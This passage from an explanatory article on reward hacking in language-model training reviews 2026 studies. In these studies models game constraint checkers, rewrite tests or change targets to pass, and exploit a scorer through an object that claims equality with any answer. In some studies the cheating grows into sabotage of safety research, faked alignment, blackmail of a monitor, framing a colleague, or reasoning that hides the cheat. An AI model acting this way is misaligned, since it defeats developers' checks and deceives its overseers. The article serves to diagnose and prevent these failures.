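Each gap is only 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, but all four are in the same direction. A model could earn the new points by listing objects without using them to answer. On the chart task, where a language model checked whether the answer fitted the image, a similar term lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the checker's reliability. But the task also changed, and the same model was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the chart result lacks a held-out measure.

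The average score can also rise while some responses get worse. The largest model's average under the second reward rose by 0.22 on a ten-point scale, yet the judge scored 26.4% of its responses below the starting model's. Some of those differences will be noise in the judging, and a developer could estimate how much by comparing two sets of responses from the starting model.

### What a matched run can reveal

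A program that checks responses exactly can still reward bad ones. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints that a program can check. When one constraint required exactly five numbers in the response, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Judges gave that response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

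The researchers then trained models in five settings, using the checking program as the reward. On average, the share of prompts whose constraints were met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 according to a judge not used in training. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts that the models had passed before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss.

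To protect quality, Yoon and colleagues tried adding a bonus for responses that were likely under the starting model, given the request without its constraints. They also designed a restricted version, CALIF, which adds a fixed bonus only if the response's likelihood lies between those of two reference answers, one written with the constraints and one without. A response above that range gets no reward, even if it meets the constraints. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B.

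| Training | Constraints met | Quality out of 10 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checking program only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| With CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The matched run in the second row shows that the checking program alone lowered quality by 1.82 points, and that the likelihood bonus lowered it by only another 0.25. A developer who compared the third row only with the first would wrongly attribute the whole loss of about two points to the bonus. The bonus mainly changed the form of the failure, from very short answers to long, repetitive ones. At the average likelihoods reported, the bonus came to only about 0.02 per response before training and 0.05 afterwards.

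CALIF kept quality at its starting level but lost about two thirds of the gain in constraints met. A stronger KL penalty did worse, as the model met only 23.0% of the constraints once the penalty was high enough to restore quality. On three other benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for the checking program alone.

### Checking the measure itself

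The held-out measure can have its own faults. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under several rewards and ran more than one scorer on each trained model's saved answers. The measure was Pass@32, the share of problems for which a scorer accepts at least one of 32 answers. On mathematics, all five scorers showed gains of 28 to 33 percentage points, and their estimates for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points.

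The results for code were much less clear. Before any training, two language models acting as judges accepted at least one answer to 96.0% and 95.5% of the problems, which left little room to measure an improvement. The trained models scored 0.24 to 1.43 percentage points higher, a gain of one to six problems out of 421. For two runs that differed only in their seed, the gains were two and six problems with the smaller judge, and three in both runs with the larger one.

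Pass@32 magnifies a judge's leniency. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of 32 bad answers 81% of the time. In a separate comparison of two models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the larger judge gave scores about 5 to 9 points higher than running the tests did.

Running the tests isn't automatically safer, however. Fetanat found four defects in the study's own test program:

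- It defined the checking function for HumanEval but never called it.
- It stored another benchmark's tests as text and never ran them.
- Six analysis scripts counted a program that passed more than half its tests as fully correct.
- A submitted program could return an object that reported itself equal to any expected answer.

Each defect could turn a failure into a pass, but never the reverse. Fetanat withheld the affected results and excluded the models trained on that signal. Before using a scorer for training or evaluation, a developer can catch these faults by submitting answers known to be wrong, including an empty program and one that returns such an object.

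### Watching reward hacking emerge and spread

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which a program can compute the true reward. The model must combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file contains the problem and a place for the answer, and a second contains the test. The model can fill in the expression honestly, or it can cheat by changing the target in the first file or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The training reward consists of a reward for passing the test and a simple format reward. The true reward, which is never used in training, depends on whether the expression solves the original problem.

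When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first, but the susceptible ones started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

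Selecting fine-tuning data with a flawed reward keeps the examples that exploit that reward. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any approach they tried.

The cheating spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, the share of that model's passing programs that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. There, the model copied expected outputs into its programs instead of rewriting the tests. A smaller language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

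The researchers also tried reducing the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to as little as 0.25. In this task, a program can reliably detect cheating by checking whether the model changed the files. The penalty brought cheating below 20% and let the true reward keep improving. However, a cheat worth 0.25 still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 25% chance of success. In general, penalising the behaviour a monitor flags can lower the number of flags without making the behaviour less common.

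Instructions not to change the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter version reduced the true reward to zero. A falling hacking rate is therefore an improvement only if real success does not fall too.

### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how developers can trace an odd behaviour back to the reward that caused it. Starting with GPT‑5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT‑5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The first lead came from people rather than an evaluation. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when OpenAI looked for verbal tics, a safety researcher asked it to include those two words.

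After a larger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT‑5.4, OpenAI compared responses across the settings that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other settings. If the word had simply become more common in general, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across settings.

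The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of this but not the rise from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined responses produced during reinforcement learning, comparing the rewards for responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison rules out differences between tasks, but the responses with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the creature with a neutral word and scoring the response again would test whether the word itself raised the reward.

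OpenAI's last step was to explain why the model also mentioned goblins where the Nerdy reward never applied. It tracked these mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Reinforcement learning had changed a model that all the settings shared. Reused data probably strengthened the pattern, since developers often fine-tune a model on its own responses, which can make a rewarded phrase more common in the next round. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data, and its investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

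OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed its reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT‑5.5 had already started training by then, and it used these words more than GPT‑5.4 did, even though GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding agent. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the overuse is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI describes no matched training run without that reward.

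Auditors without access to the rewards can estimate them from a model's responses before and after training. If the trained policy is the best one under a KL penalty with price $\beta$, rearranging the earlier formula for that policy gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of responses by the original model, and use the network's score as the estimated reward. They then break the score into features and look for those that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real rewards, and the features identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. The method needs examples of the fault,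 so it is better at explaining a known problem than at finding a new one.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit a reward may also start to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. Anthropic reported this in 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, in prompts or training documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments that allowed the cheats. As Jose and Stastny recount, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, pretended to be aligned and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating.

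Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on evaluations of misbehaviour, such as blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models trained in a version without the loopholes did not score worse, and models trained with inoculation prompting had scores close to theirs.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. In interviews and debates, the model then approved of reward hacking. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A model's stated attitudes were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would affect it.

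Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's finding have had weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models often learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour varied between models, tests and seeds. After training on documents about the cheats, one 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials with one seed and 39% with another. A control run without loopholes also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so comparing the cheating model only with its starting point would have overstated the effect of learning to cheat. With a stronger KL penalty, a larger model more often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt, so reading the reasoning alone can miss reward hacking.

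Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments without first telling them about the cheats. Both learned to cheat and did so more often in some unfamiliar environments, but their scores on the tests of misbehaviour from Anthropic's study stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to associate it with a malicious character, but they can't rule out that their training was too weak or too narrow.

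Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but it does not regularly do so. These experiments all involved deliberate cheating on code, so they provide little evidence about a model that learns to collect a bonus for brevity or tone. If a model has learned to tamper with its tests, the evidence justifies checking it for unrelated misbehaviour before using that checkpoint further.

### When to stop a run and remove a term

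Developers should choose the conditions for stopping before the run starts, when no one has yet seen a promising reward curve. The limits have to allow for noise. On 500 held-out questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point fall at one check means little, while a continued fall over several checks is a reason to stop. These signs also call for stopping:

- The added term approaches its maximum while the base reward falls.
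- Reviewers reject most of the responses whose reward has risen since the start of training.
- Length, repetition or the use of one phrase changes sharply, and a reading of the responses shows no benefit to users.
- The rewarded habit becomes common on prompts where the term doesn't apply.
- The model changes a test, a grader or a log to gain reward. One confirmed case is enough, because such cheating can spread within 100 steps.

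Developers can then use the matched run to decide whether to remove the term. If the fault appears only when the term is present, they should remove it, or redesign it and repeat the tests. If the fault also appears without the term, as the loss of quality did in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, removing the term won't be enough and the base reward needs repair.

Removing a term from the reward ends the incentive for a behaviour but doesn't erase what the model has learned. Developers should restart from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, and remove responses that show it from any data they plan to reuse, including data for the next model.
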